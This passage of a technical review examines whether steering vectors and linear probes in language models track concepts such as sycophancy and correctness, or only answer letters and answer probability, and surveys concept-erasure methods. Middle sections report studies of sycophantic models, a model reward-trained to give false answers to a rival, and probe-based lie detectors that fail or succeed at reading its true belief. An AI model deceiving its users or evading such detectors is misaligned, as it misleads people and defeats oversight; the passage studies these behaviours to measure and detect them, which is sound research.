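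Toxicity hardly rose until steering was strong enough to damage the text. Strong steering damaged summaries in general, as the models first invented facts that fitted the target and then, at higher strengths, repeated words associated with it. The repetition suggests that these vectors carry vocabulary as well as a general property. One of the two sentiment measures relies on a list of positive and negative words, so it would give a high score to a vector that only added positive words. The other, a trained classifier, gave similar results.

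The minimal-difference pairs of Xu and colleagues allow a more direct test of vocabulary, because their targets have three levels of detail. For example, a level 1 target may be to express autonomy. The level 2 target is then to express autonomy through self-directed choice, and the level 3 target is to do so by using the word "self-authored". The table gives GPT-4.1 mini's average scores, from 0 to 4, for Gemma 2 9B's free-text answers on the personality targets.

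| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Prompt with three examples | 2.71 | 2.94 | 3.18 |
| Mean-difference vector | 3.16 | 3.17 | 0.05 |
| Vector trained directly for steering | 3.15 | 3.63 | 2.34 |

The mean-difference vector worked well for the two broader targets but had no effect on the specific word at level 3, "self-authored", even though that word was in one answer of each pair and not in the other. The pattern was similar in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A vector that mainly represented one particular word should do best at level 3, so these results count against the simplest version of the wording explanation. The vector could still make many words about independence slightly more likely, which could raise the scores at the first two levels without producing "self-authored".

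#### Vectors built from lettered questions

Gao and colleagues tested whether vectors derived from questions with lettered answers carry over to free text. They applied the hallucination, refusal and sycophancy vectors of Panickssery and colleagues to the published open-ended questions in Llama 2 7B and 13B Chat, and generated 918 responses of up to 100 tokens. Three language models scored each response from 0 to 10, and the researchers used the median. Two people also scored 180 of the responses without knowing the model, the steering strength or the automatic scores. An author who didn't know these either settled the larger disagreements. The final human scores correlated at 0.93 with the automatic ones.

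The table shows the effect of steering on the log-odds of the letter that matches the behaviour, and on the score in free text. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Behaviour | Model | Lettered questions | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 7B | 2.82 | 0.29 (−0.65 to 1.24) |
| Hallucination | 13B | 3.81 | 2.72 (1.66 to 3.82) |
| Refusal | 7B | 2.80 | −0.36 (−0.96 to 0.04) |
| Refusal | 13B | 3.76 | 0.10 (−0.16 to 0.44) |
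| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 | 1.74 (1.00 to 2.55) |
| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 | 0.49 (−0.04 to 1.13) |

Averaged over the two models, hallucination rose in both lettered questions and free text, refusal rose only in lettered questions, and sycophancy rose only in free text. A researcher who used only lettered questions would have kept the refusal vector and discarded the sycophancy vector. But no behaviour clearly rose in free text in both models. The rise in hallucination came mainly from the 13B model, and the rise in sycophancy came mainly from the 7B model.

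The vector's effect on refusal hardly changed when Gao and colleagues swapped A and B, so the refusal result can't be due to the vector following the letter. It may be due to the questions. One of the three judges recorded no change in refusal, which would happen if the models' responses were already at one end of the scale. The comparison also isn't exact, because the lettered test used a strength of 1 and the free-text test used 2.

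The hallucination score has a different weakness. A reply can get the highest score either by confidently inventing something or by endorsing a false premise, and sycophantic replies often endorse false premises. A vector that made the 13B model more agreeable could therefore raise its hallucination score, as could one that damaged its recall of facts.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. It compares average scores in free text under three conditions: steering against a behaviour, no steering, and steering towards it.

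| Behaviour | Against | None | Towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering could raise or lower sycophancy as intended, but it could only lower refusal. Hallucination increased by the same amount whichever way the researchers steered, as one would expect if any strong disturbance caused errors. Testing only the positive direction would have made the hallucination vector look successful. Steering also prevented some responses from ending, which a test that checks only the next letter can't detect. The researchers excluded 12 of the 288 sets of responses, all from Llama 3.1, because at least one response in each set never finished.

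Across the two studies, sycophancy has the strongest evidence of transfer from lettered questions to free text, even though its vector failed the lettered test in Llama 2. The evidence for hallucination is weaker than the large effect in the 13B model suggests. A comparison with random vectors of the same length would help, but Gao and colleagues generated free text only with the three behaviour vectors or with no steering.

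### What success in free text excludes

If a prompt contains no options, a preference for A or for the top row can't explain why the reply changes. The vector may still contain a letter component, which takes up part of its length without contributing to the effect. A weak result in free text therefore doesn't show that the concept is missing from the vector, because the letter component may have diluted it.

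A direction that works on new wording and open-ended answers may still represent only phrasing or tone. Suppose a vector only makes "You're right" a more likely opening. Once the model has written those words, it may go on to agree that the Earth is flat, much as a chat model tends to justify an answer letter it has been given. The rest of the reply would then be sycophantic, even though the vector represented only a phrase.

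Two tests could detect this. In the first, the researcher starts the reply with "You're right" and lets the unsteered model continue. If the reply is as sycophantic as a steered one, the phrase is enough to explain the effect. In the second, the researcher starts every reply with the same neutral words, such as "The shape of the Earth is", and steers only what follows. A vector that works through the opening phrase should lose most of its effect, while a vector for sycophancy should still make "flat" more likely.

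Tone needs a separate score from agreement, because a judge asked about sycophancy may give a high score to a warm reply that corrects the user, such as "You're right that the horizon looks flat, but the Earth is round". With factual claims, the researcher can score separately how friendly the reply is and whether it accepts the user's false claim. Steering that raises only the friendliness score has made the model more polite. If steering makes the model accept false claims more often, the researcher still needs to test true claims, as in Buchan's test, to find out whether the vector increases deference to the user or agreement of every kind.

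## Whether the direction tracks the concept or the answer the model finds likely

A sycophancy direction that still works with new answer letters, new wording and free-text replies may track which answer the model finds likely rather than sycophancy. The likelihood of an answer usually changes together with the concept, because a good model tends to assign higher probability to correct and safe answers.

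### Answer mass

A model can word the same answer in many ways. Suppose someone asks it what shape the Earth is, and it would give these replies with these probabilities.

| Reply | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "It's flat." | 30% | flat |
| "It's round." | 22% | round |
| "The Earth is a sphere." | 18% | round |
| "Round." | 15% | round |
| "Flat, as the horizon shows." | 5% | flat |
| "I don't know." | 10% | none |

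The most likely single reply is "It's flat", but the replies that call the Earth round have a total probability of 55%, compared with 35% for those that call it flat. These totals are the answer masses. Yu and colleagues call the set of all replies that give the same answer an answer basin.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) explains why single replies can mislead. Phrasings of the same answer, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for probability, so a phrasing of the right answer can get less probability than a wrong answer that has fewer phrasings. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), this competition can't change the choice between listed options if all unlisted replies together have less probability than the gap between the top two options. If the options here are "It's flat" and "It's round",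 the gap is 8 percentage points and the unlisted replies have 48%, so the competition can change the choice.

When a model answers in free text, researchers can estimate the probability of each answer by sampling many replies and counting how many give it. For multiple-choice questions with lettered options, Yu and colleagues average each option's logit over different orders of the options.

Changing the answer key can't remove this confound, as the same averaging shows. Averaging over the four layouts in the earlier example cancels the preferences for the letter A and the top row, but it leaves the preference for "Disagree". That preference is 1 unit of log-odds, which gives "Disagree" 73% of the probability mass whatever its letter. The preference term therefore stays in the mean difference if the correct answer has more mass on most questions.

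### The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis

In September 2026, Yu and colleagues proposed that answer mass explains the directions researchers find for correctness, safety and bias in question answering. Their Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis includes one claim about states before the answer and one about states after it, and they make a separate claim about steering.

The first claim uses the concentration of the answers,

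$$C(q)=\sum_a m_q(a)^2,$$

where $m_q(a)$ is the mass of answer $a$ to question $q$. Concentration is the probability that two independent replies give the same answer. It is about 0.44 in the example above and would be 1 for a model that always answered "round". The claim is that a single direction $w_Q$ orders all questions by concentration. For any two questions $q$ and $q'$ with different concentrations,

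$$\left[C(q)-C(q')\right]\,w_Q^\top\left[h(q)-h(q')\right]>0,$$

where $h(q)$ is the state at the end of the prompt. In words, the question with the more concentrated answers always scores higher.

The second claim concerns the state at the end of an answer. Let $\bar h_q(a)$ be the average state over the ways of giving answer $a$. For any two answers to one question with different masses,

$$\log\frac{m_q(a)}{m_q(b)}\;w_A^\top\left[\bar h_q(a)-\bar h_q(b)\right]>0.$$

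The answer with more mass always scores higher along $w_A$, and $w_A$ is the same for every question.

The claim about steering concerns a vector that points from less likely to more likely answers. Let $G(a)$ be the logarithm of the factor by which steering changes the mass of $a$. With a positive strength,

$$\log\frac{m_q(a)}{m_q(b)}\,\left[G(a)-G(b)\right]>0.$$

Steering with the vector would raise the probability of whichever answer was already ahead. If "Agree" starts at 70% and "Disagree" at 30%, the vector might move them to 77% and 23%. If "Disagree" starts ahead, the same vector favours "Disagree".

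These inequalities describe an ideal without exceptions, so the experiments measure how often they hold. Yu and colleagues used base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants. The models were Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion. They trained probes on 500 questions to predict concentration from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. The probes correctly ordered 63% to 78% of pairs of new questions, compared with 50% for guessing. A direction for easy or familiar questions could produce the same result, because such questions usually have more concentrated answers. Concentration also doesn't identify the preferred answer, so this result is less relevant to concept directions than the tests at the end of the answer.

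### Probes trained with and against answer mass

To separate correctness from mass, Yu and colleagues used the same labels to train two kinds of probe to score correct answers above wrong ones. The aligned probe learned from pairs in which the correct answer had much more mass than the wrong one, and the conflict probe from pairs in which it had much less. The researchers tested both on the same new questions from ARC-Challenge (school science), BBQ (social bias) and SafetyBench (safety).

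In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, the aligned probe scored above a baseline and the conflict probe scored below it. The baseline picks the option whose text has the highest average log-probability per token after the question. A probe that used only correctness should have scored about the same after either kind of training, so the probability the model assigned to an answer strongly influenced what the probes learned.

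A probe can fall below this baseline without reversing, though. The baseline gets between 50% and 65% of ARC-Challenge questions right, whereas a probe that systematically avoided correct answers would score below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing among four options.

The researchers also ran this test on maths problems from GSM8K, with 128 solutions to each problem written by the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 3B. In aligned training, an average of 108 solutions gave the correct answer and 1 gave its rival. In conflict training, the averages were 26 and 102. On 188 new problems, the aligned probe chose a correct solution 78.7% of the time and the conflict probe 70.7%. A probe that preferred low-mass answers would mostly have chosen wrong solutions, because rare answers are usually wrong, so the conflict probe had not learned that preference here. But if most of the solutions were correct,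 a random choice would also often be right, so 70.7% is weak evidence that the probe detected correctness.

The choice of pairs also matters, because Yu and colleagues took those with the largest gaps in each direction. Questions on which a model strongly prefers a wrong answer may be unusual, for example because they are ambiguous or the answer key is wrong. An ordinary training set would contain mostly aligned pairs, so the conflict probe shows how training on conflicting pairs can affect a probe, not how a typical probe behaves.

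#### Training only on wrong answers

A second experiment removed correctness from the training labels. For each of 100 questions, the researchers took the wrong answers to which the model gave the highest and lowest probability, and trained probes to score the more likely one higher. The table shows the percentage of new questions for which these probes chose the correct answer.

| Model | ARC-Challenge, baseline | ARC-Challenge, probe | SafetyBench, baseline | SafetyBench, probe |
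|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.0 | 78.0 | 55.0 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.4 | 81.0 | 51.7 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.6 | 69.7 | 45.0 | 53.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.4 | 83.3 | 51.7 | 66.7 |

These probes can't have learned a yes-or-no distinction between correct and wrong answers, because every answer in training was wrong. But they may have learned something other than mass. For example, if a question asks what plants take in from the air to make sugar, "nitrogen" is wrong but more plausible than "granite", and a model will probably assign it a higher probability. A probe for how well an answer fits the question would also rank "nitrogen" above "granite", and would rank "carbon dioxide" above both.

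Some of the probe's advantage over the baseline may come from better training labels. Its labels, the masses, came from prompts that listed all the options, while the baseline scored each option's text without showing the others. A probe that predicted mass perfectly would have the same accuracy as the model's own letter answers, averaged over the option orders, so the accuracy of those answers would be a more informative comparison.

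Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, interpret a very similar measurement as evidence that the direction tracks correctness. For each of 50 questions, they subtract the average state at the end of the wrong answers from the state at the end of the correct one. They then average these differences and score new answers along the resulting direction. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, this direction got 80.0% on ARC-Challenge, compared with 48% for the log-probability of the option texts. They conclude that the model has more information about correctness than its output uses. But the wrong-only probe, which was trained without any correct answers, reached 78.0% in the base version of the same model, so a score near 80% is consistent with a direction that tracks either correctness or the answer the model finds likely.

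Their tests across tasks are a problem for both. Directions from ARC-Challenge, MMLU biology and TruthfulQA had cosine similarities of at most 0.31 in five models, and most were below 0.17. Other differences between the datasets could lower these values. But the ARC direction also scored 11 to 27 points below the log-probability baseline on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose a sensible continuation. A direction taken from one task therefore doesn't work as a general direction for correctness or for mass. Yu and colleagues claim only that the directions are shared across questions for a fixed way of measuring mass and recording states, but their account would be less useful if every dataset needed its own direction.

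### Steering towards the likelier answer

Yu and colleagues tested the claim about steering in one model, the base version of Gemma 3 4B. They averaged the difference vectors between correct and wrong answers over 100 BBQ questions and, separately, over 300 SafetyBench questions. The model gave the correct answer more probability on all of these questions. They then added each averaged vector, unchanged, while the model scored the options of other questions.

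On both datasets, the answer with more probability mass, whether correct or wrong, gained more log-probability from steering. A vector built to favour correct answers can therefore raise the log-probability of a wrong answer more than that of the correct one, though this does not mean that the model's choice changed.

The vector came only from aligned questions, which confound correctness with mass just as a single answer key confounds a concept with a letter. The experiment shows that such a vector can follow mass, but a vector from a balanced mixture of aligned and conflicting questions might behave differently.

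Yu and colleagues also built vectors from conflicting pairs, again subtracting wrong answers from correct ones, to see how the source questions affect a vector. When they projected the aligned and conflict vectors onto two dimensions with PCA, the two sets pointed in nearly opposite directions. The plots can exaggerate this opposition, because PCA can leave out what the two sets share, as it did with balanced letters. For example, suppose the vectors are $c+r$ and $c-r$, where $c$ (correctness) and $r$ (mass) are perpendicular and equally long. The full vectors are then perpendicular, but in a plot without $c$ they point in exactly opposite directions. Computing the cosine similarity of the full vectors would avoid this problem.

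The same caution applies to the plots in which correct and wrong answers overlap as the gap in mass shrinks, because states that overlap in two dimensions may be separate in one of the thousands of other dimensions.

Larger gaps also produced longer and more consistent difference vectors between correct and wrong answers. Questions for which the model gives one answer a much higher probability therefore have more influence on a steering vector. Vectors from these questions steered the model more strongly, but giving the vectors the same length removed much of this advantage.

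A failure to steer a model towards correct answers doesn't by itself suggest that the direction tracks the answer the model finds likely. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters on arithmetic puzzles that require search and backtracking. Near the end of the solution, linear probes had an AUC of about 0.94 for predicting whether the final answer would be correct. Yet no direction consistently improved the answers, even when the researchers optimised a vector directly to make correct ones more likely.

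### What a model believes, prefers and says

The argument that a "correctness" direction represents the probability a model assigns to an answer, rather than correctness, assumes that this probability is distinct from whether the model represents the answer as correct.

- What the model believes. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, define a default belief as the position that a model's ordinary assistant persona states consistently when it has no incentive to lie. They check this by sampling five answers.
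- What the model prefers, meaning the answer with the most mass in the current prompt.
- What the model says, meaning the reply it actually gives. If "flat" has a mass of 35%, the model will say that the Earth is flat in about a third of sampled replies, although it prefers "round".

Not every study separates belief from preference. *BayesBench* (2026) asks a model for a verdict with the options in both orders and treats the average probability of the letters as the model's belief. This definition makes belief almost the same as answer mass. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses a probe, and counts a false statement as a belief if the probe classifies it as true.

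A direction might track any of three things, and the table shows when they differ. The claim is that the Earth is flat, except in the second case, where it is an obscure falsehood.

| Situation | True answer | Believed answer | Answer with more mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree |
| The model has the fact wrong | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| The model knows the fact, but the user presses it to agree | Disagree | Disagree | Agree |

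The conflicts in the ARC-Challenge experiment probably belong mostly to the second case. No user is pushing for a wrong answer in these questions, so a model that gives the wrong option more probability may believe that option. A direction that tracks belief would then reverse on these questions, just as a direction that tracks probability would. The results are evidence against the direction tracking the dataset's correct answers, but no internal state could match those answers on facts that the model has wrong. The steering result is also consistent with a direction that tracks belief, since steering a model towards what it believes would strengthen its errors.

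A model may give an answer a high probability for reasons other than believing it. A base model predicts text, so it may give a common misconception a higher probability because people often repeat it. In a chat model, instructions and training to be helpful also affect which answer is likely. The main experiments used base models of modest size, in which it is harder to separate a stable belief from a prediction of what a text will say next.

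#### Bias and safety questions

This objection could also apply to bias and safety, because the labels in these experiments are the datasets' correct answers and most of the conflicts could again be errors. A model could, however, represent an answer as biased or unsafe and still assign it a higher probability than the alternatives.

Each BBQ item describes a situation and asks about the people in it. Yu and colleagues used the questions in which the text settles the answer. For example, a passage might describe an old man who sets up a phone quickly while his grandson struggles, and then ask who is bad with technology. If a model prefers "the old man", its answer is biased because it follows the stereotype over the passage, but the model may also treat that answer as what the passage implies. In other BBQ questions the passage confirms the stereotype, so the stereotyped answer is correct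 and the label "correct" does not mean "unbiased".

SafetyBench has a similar problem. A model may choose the option of pouring water on burning oil because it wrongly represents this as safe. A direction for what the model represents as safe would score this option highly.

A researcher could address the objection by asking the model which option in each item is unsafe and, separately, which option to choose. The informative items are those where the model identifies the unsafe option and then chooses it. Such items occur naturally when pressure from a user makes the model sycophantic.

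### Setting truth against likelihood

Several studies from September and October 2026 come closer to the third case in the table, although none was designed to test the Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis. Von Klinski and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model, a scoring rule that rewards false answers and several examples that follow it. This made the false answer to the next question more likely than the true one, even though the study used only questions that the default assistant answers correctly.

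A probe that detects only likelihood should get an AUC near 0 on these questions. The table compares five probes from earlier work and one by von Klinski and colleagues. In the compliance test, the true answer breaks a formatting instruction and the false one follows it. In the persona test, a true and a false reply both follow the same instruction to play a character, such as a flat-Earther.

| Training data | Likelihood test | Compliance test | Persona test |
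|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.982 | 0.070 | 0.607 |
| The same statements as an assistant's replies | 1.000 | 0.105 | 0.885 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 1.000 | 0.141 | 0.328 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.399 | 0.170 | 0.438 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.639 | 0.032 | 0.901 |
| New probe | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.976 |

The first three probes ranked true answers above false ones almost perfectly, even though the prompt made the false answers more likely. An answer's likelihood in the current prompt therefore can't explain every truth direction. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), which uses a probe of the first kind, acknowledges that its probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. The likelihood test makes likelihood a less probable explanation, at least in this model. But none of the three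 probes tracks truth alone, because they mostly scored the false answer higher when it was the one that followed the instruction.

The new probe's training data included questions where the system prompt instructed the model to give the false answer. On those questions, the false answer had more than 99% of the two candidates' combined probability, but the label still marked the true answer. The other training statements had no such instruction. The researchers designed this mixture to remove the confounds in the likelihood and compliance tests, so the probe's perfect scores on those tests are unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on the persona test is more independent evidence.

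These results don't contradict the experiments of Yu and colleagues, in which the model often seems to have been mistaken. Someone who thinks the direction represents answer mass could also reply that the probes measure the mass an answer would have in a neutral prompt. But that is close to the definition of default belief, so the disagreement is then more about which prompt's mass the direction represents than about whether it represents belief or mass.

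#### A model that has learned to give false answers

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, examined a sharper conflict between truth and preference. A prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, which it must report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The letters that stand for 0 and 1 change on every trial. After training with rewards, Gemma 2 9B gave the rival the false answer every time.

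A probe trained to read the true value, using only conversations with allies, had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, averaged over three training runs. With allies, the true value is always the answer the model should give, so the probe's labels fit both. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. The score with rivals would be expected if the probe followed the model's preferred answer.

A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same states, so the true value was still readable just before the model gave the opposite answer. Separating the labels may not explain the whole improvement, because this probe also had about twice as many examples, including labelled ones with rivals. The secret value was also in the prompt, so the probe may have read a copy of the input rather than a belief.

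Passing a test on new conversations with allies doesn't establish what a probe trained on such conversations detects. In Llama 3.1 8B, which followed instructions to deceive rather than learning from rewards, one probe was trained with the prompt under test and another with a different version of the prompt. Both were perfect on new conversations with allies. On a shared set of conversations with rivals, the first scored 0.080 and the second 0.986.

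#### When the model repeats an error

Some probes seem to follow the answer a model keeps. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a factual question was correct, then left the probe unchanged as the conversation continued. When the user only asked Qwen2.5 7B to answer again, 81 wrong answers, covering 80 distinct questions, stayed wrong. Yet the probe's score rose on 79 of those questions. The score also rose when the user supplied the correct answer and the model adopted it.

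The likelihood of the answer text often rose on the same turns as the probe's score, so the probe may have tracked that likelihood. But the model's stated confidence fell as the conversation went on. When the model had to judge whether its own answer was true, the probability of "true" barely changed, except when the user argued for a wrong answer. These measures therefore can't all reflect a single belief. The probe result held on new questions for Qwen2.5 7B and had some support in Llama 3 8B, but it did not hold on new questions in the four other models.

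#### Correct answers that the model almost never gives

The strongest evidence against mass as a complete explanation comes from an earlier study. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a book or who married whom. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and measured how often a score put a correct answer above an incorrect one:

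$$K=\frac{\text{correct–incorrect pairs in the right order}}{\text{all correct–incorrect pairs}}.$$

A linear probe on the hidden states did better in every model than three scores from the output: the probability of the answer text, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer true. The probe's relative advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% in Llama 3 8B to 57% in Gemma 2 9B.

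The first two scores apply to single phrasings and don't add up the different ways of naming a person, so this gap isn't a direct comparison with answer mass. The questions on which all 1,000 samples were wrong allow a more direct comparison. The researchers added the correct answer to the list by hand, and in 9% of the questions the probe scored it above every wrong answer. An answer with a mass of 0.3% would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples, so these correct answers probably had less mass than that. The model must have given some of the wrong answers more mass, but the probe ranked them lower.

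A direction that only followed the probability the model gives each answer should do the opposite. However, the added answers came from a database while the wrong answers were the model's own samples, so the probe may have benefited from a difference in form. Adding wrong names from the same database would test this. If the probe still ranked the correct name first, it would be using information that the answer probabilities don't contain.

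## Removing the answer component from a concept direction

If a sycophancy direction also responds to the answer letter, a researcher can collect better-balanced questions or try to remove the letter's component from the existing direction. Several methods remove an unwanted property from activations. Most were designed to stop classifiers from using attributes such as gender, but the same mathematics applies to an answer letter.

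### Three erasure methods

The simplest method is to choose a direction $u$ for the letter and delete each state's component along it, as Ye and colleagues did with steering vectors. This leaves nothing along $u$, but a classifier may still read the letter from other directions, especially if the researcher chose $u$ by intuition. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, found that dozens to hundreds of directions carried information about gender in word vectors. A better choice for $u$ is the difference between the average state at A and the average state at B. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) calls this method mean projection.

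Ravfogel and colleagues proposed iterative null-space projection (INLP), which learns the directions one at a time.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the letter from the states.
2. Project the states onto the classifier's null space, the set of vectors that its weights map to zero. With two letters, this deletes one direction.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected states, and repeat until no classifier does better than always guessing the more common letter.

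Each round disables one classifier. Once the process reaches its stopping point, no linear classifier can do better than always guessing the most common label, but stopping earlier doesn't guarantee this. On word vectors, 35 rounds cut a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network was still 85.0% accurate, because the method removes only what linear classifiers can use.

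Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) replaces the rounds with one calculation. *LEACE* (2023) proves that linear predictors can't beat a constant guess if and only if the average state is the same for every letter. The proof covers all convex losses, which researchers normally use to train linear probes. With such a loss, replacing each state with the average for its letter never increases a linear predictor's average loss. If those averages are equal, the predictor then receives the same input for every letter and can only make a constant guess.

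Mean projection also makes the averages equal. LEACE does so with the smallest possible average squared change to the states:

$$r(h)=h-W^{+}PW(h-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average state, $W$ rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. $P$ projects onto the directions in which the rescaled states covary with the letter. The guarantee holds on the data used to fit the formula, and only approximately on new data.

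Keeping the change small matters when researchers erase a concept to find out what a model relies on. In BERT, an older language model, 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions and still left some linear information about parts of speech, whereas LEACE deleted 17. Using LEACE to remove part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B raised the model's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24, so much of that larger increase came from the method rather than from the loss of part-of-speech information.

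### Erasing a letter that usually agrees with the concept

Suppose the state at a supplied answer is

$$h=t\,c+y\,a,$$

where $c$ and $a$ are perpendicular and have length 1. The sign $t$ is +1 for a sycophantic answer and −1 for an honest one, and $y$ is +1 for A and −1 for B. Both signs are balanced, but they agree in 90% of the training items, so their correlation is $0.9-0.1=0.8$.

The average state at A is then $a+0.8c$, and the average at B is its opposite. The direction that covaries with the letter is therefore $a+0.8c$, which contains a large part of the concept. Deleting it leaves only the direction $c-0.8a$, along which a state scores

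$$(t\,c+y\,a)\cdot(c-0.8a)=t-0.8y.$$

| Concept | Letter | Share of training items | Share if counterbalanced | Score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sycophantic | A | 45% | 25% | 0.2 |
| sycophantic | B | 5% | 25% | 1.8 |
| honest | A | 5% | 25% | −1.8 |
| honest | B | 45% | 25% | −0.2 |

The removal has reversed the letter's influence, but this isn't visible in the training data, where the average score is zero for both letters. In counterbalanced data, the average is −0.8 for A and 0.8 for B, a correlation of about −0.62 between score and letter. A sycophantic B answer now scores nine times as high as a sycophantic A answer.

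The scores still have the right sign for the concept in all four cases, but 90% of the training items now lie close to zero, where a little noise would cause many errors. The example also shows that the guarantee is narrow. A linear probe trained with a convex loss would give every item the same output, but guessing A whenever the score is positive is still right for 90% of the training items.

LEACE changes the states less but leaves the same score, since it turns each state into $(t-0.8y)\,c$. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) adds a constraint to LEACE that preserves the covariance between the states and a chosen label, which here would be the concept. This scales up what remains, but the score is still proportional to $t-0.8y$.

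INLP fails in a different way, by deleting the concept after it deletes the answer. In the first round, the classifier that separates the letters by the widest margin uses $a$, and deleting $a$ leaves $t\,c$, which is what the researcher wants. But the concept still predicts the letter in 90% of the items, so the next classifier uses $c$, and INLP deletes that too.

The solution is to estimate the letter direction while holding the concept fixed. Within the sycophantic items, and likewise within the honest items, the average state at A minus the average state at B is exactly $2a$. Deleting $a$ leaves the score $t$. Ravfogel and colleagues similarly suggested refining INLP by training each classifier on items from a single class of the main task.

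This estimate depends on the 10% of items in which concept and letter disagree, which in a set of 1,000 means only 50 sycophantic Bs and 50 honest As. If the two always agreed, the letter direction would be $a+c$ and the remaining score, $t-y$, would be zero for every item. Erasure can therefore separate a concept from an answer only if the data include items in which they disagree. In counterbalanced data, the ordinary letter direction is already $a$.

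### The same reversal in chest X-rays

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. Suppose we want to keep one label and erase another that is associated with it. An erasure that equalises the averages over the whole dataset must either remove all linear information about the kept label or leave linear information about the other among items with the same value of the kept label.

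Their evidence comes from image models, but one of their datasets closely matches the example. It contains 19,237 chest X-rays, some showing a collapsed lung and some showing a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without a tube. The difference is 0.77, close to the 0.8 in the example.

He and colleagues erased the tube from the image vectors and trained linear probes to detect a collapsed lung. The table gives the probes' AUCs on new patients. The last two columns compare images that show neither a collapsed lung nor a tube with images of collapsed lungs, first without a tube and then with one.

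| Vectors | All images | Collapsed lung, no tube | Collapsed lung, tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.907 | 0.886 | 0.949 |
| LEACE | 0.731 | 0.808 | 0.614 |
| LEACE within each diagnosis | 0.865 | 0.854 | 0.887 |

A tube made a collapsed lung easier to detect in the original vectors but harder to detect after LEACE, the same reversal as in $t-0.8y$. The version in the last row, which removes the tube's direction separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung, avoided this reversal.

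That version needs enough images in all four combinations of tube and collapsed lung, and only about 100 training images in each run showed a tube without a collapsed lung. With the diagnosis known, a linear classifier could still detect the tube in new patients after erasure, with an AUC of 0.624. When the researchers fitted and tested the erasure on the same images, the AUC was close to 0.5 within each diagnosis, so the remaining signal seems to come from estimating the directions on few images. In tests on 85 pairs of facial attributes, erasing within classes preserved performance on the main task better than ordinary LEACE only when the two attributes were strongly associated.

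### A subspace that many tasks share

A researcher could also look for the output part of a vector without labelling any letters. In *DecodeShare*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Falcon 7B for directions that a model uses in many tasks when it produces an answer.

They collected a model's internal states as it generated each token, using 128 prompts per task, and subtracted each task's average. They then ran PCA on the pooled states from all the tasks and kept the components that accounted for at least 0.1% of the variance in every task. To test this shared subspace, they deleted it from the states during generation but not while the model processed the prompt.

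At layer 10, deleting a 48-dimensional shared subspace lowered average accuracy on seven forced-choice tests by 19.5 percentage points, although accuracy on one test rose from 49.6% to 52.8%. Deleting a random subspace of the same size, or one estimated from the end of the prompt, changed the average by at most 0.3 points.

Shao and colleagues also restored the deleted part, which brought back every answer that the deletion had changed. This was inevitable, because it recreated the original state. In a more informative test, they inserted the shared part from a different question, which restored the answers about as often. The shared part therefore can't mainly record which option is correct. It may contain something that the model needs to answer any question.

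A further split of a 32-dimensional subspace in Llama 2 supports this interpretation. Deleting the three dimensions that the researchers consider most closely tied to reading out tokens slightly raised accuracy, from 44.1% to 44.9%, while deleting the other 29 lowered it to 27.3%. Those 29 dimensions carried information about digits, equations and steps of reasoning, so deleting the whole subspace removes much more than an answer letter.

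The researchers then removed the shared part from steering vectors for three tasks. The table gives the average change in the margin between the two possible answers.

| Task | Answers | Original vector | Shared part removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | yes/no | 0.0383 | 0.0312 | −0.0100 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | true/false | 0.0173 | 0.0162 | −0.0005 |
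| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | good/bad | 0.0099 | 0.0154 | 0.0012 |

The remaining vectors still moved the answers, and moved them more strongly in the sentiment task. The shared part made up about 40% of each vector's length, or roughly 15% to 16% of its squared length. Gao and colleagues removed a part of almost the same size, 15.4%, without strengthening the effect on the label. However, they chose that part for its influence on the letters' logits rather than its variance across tasks.

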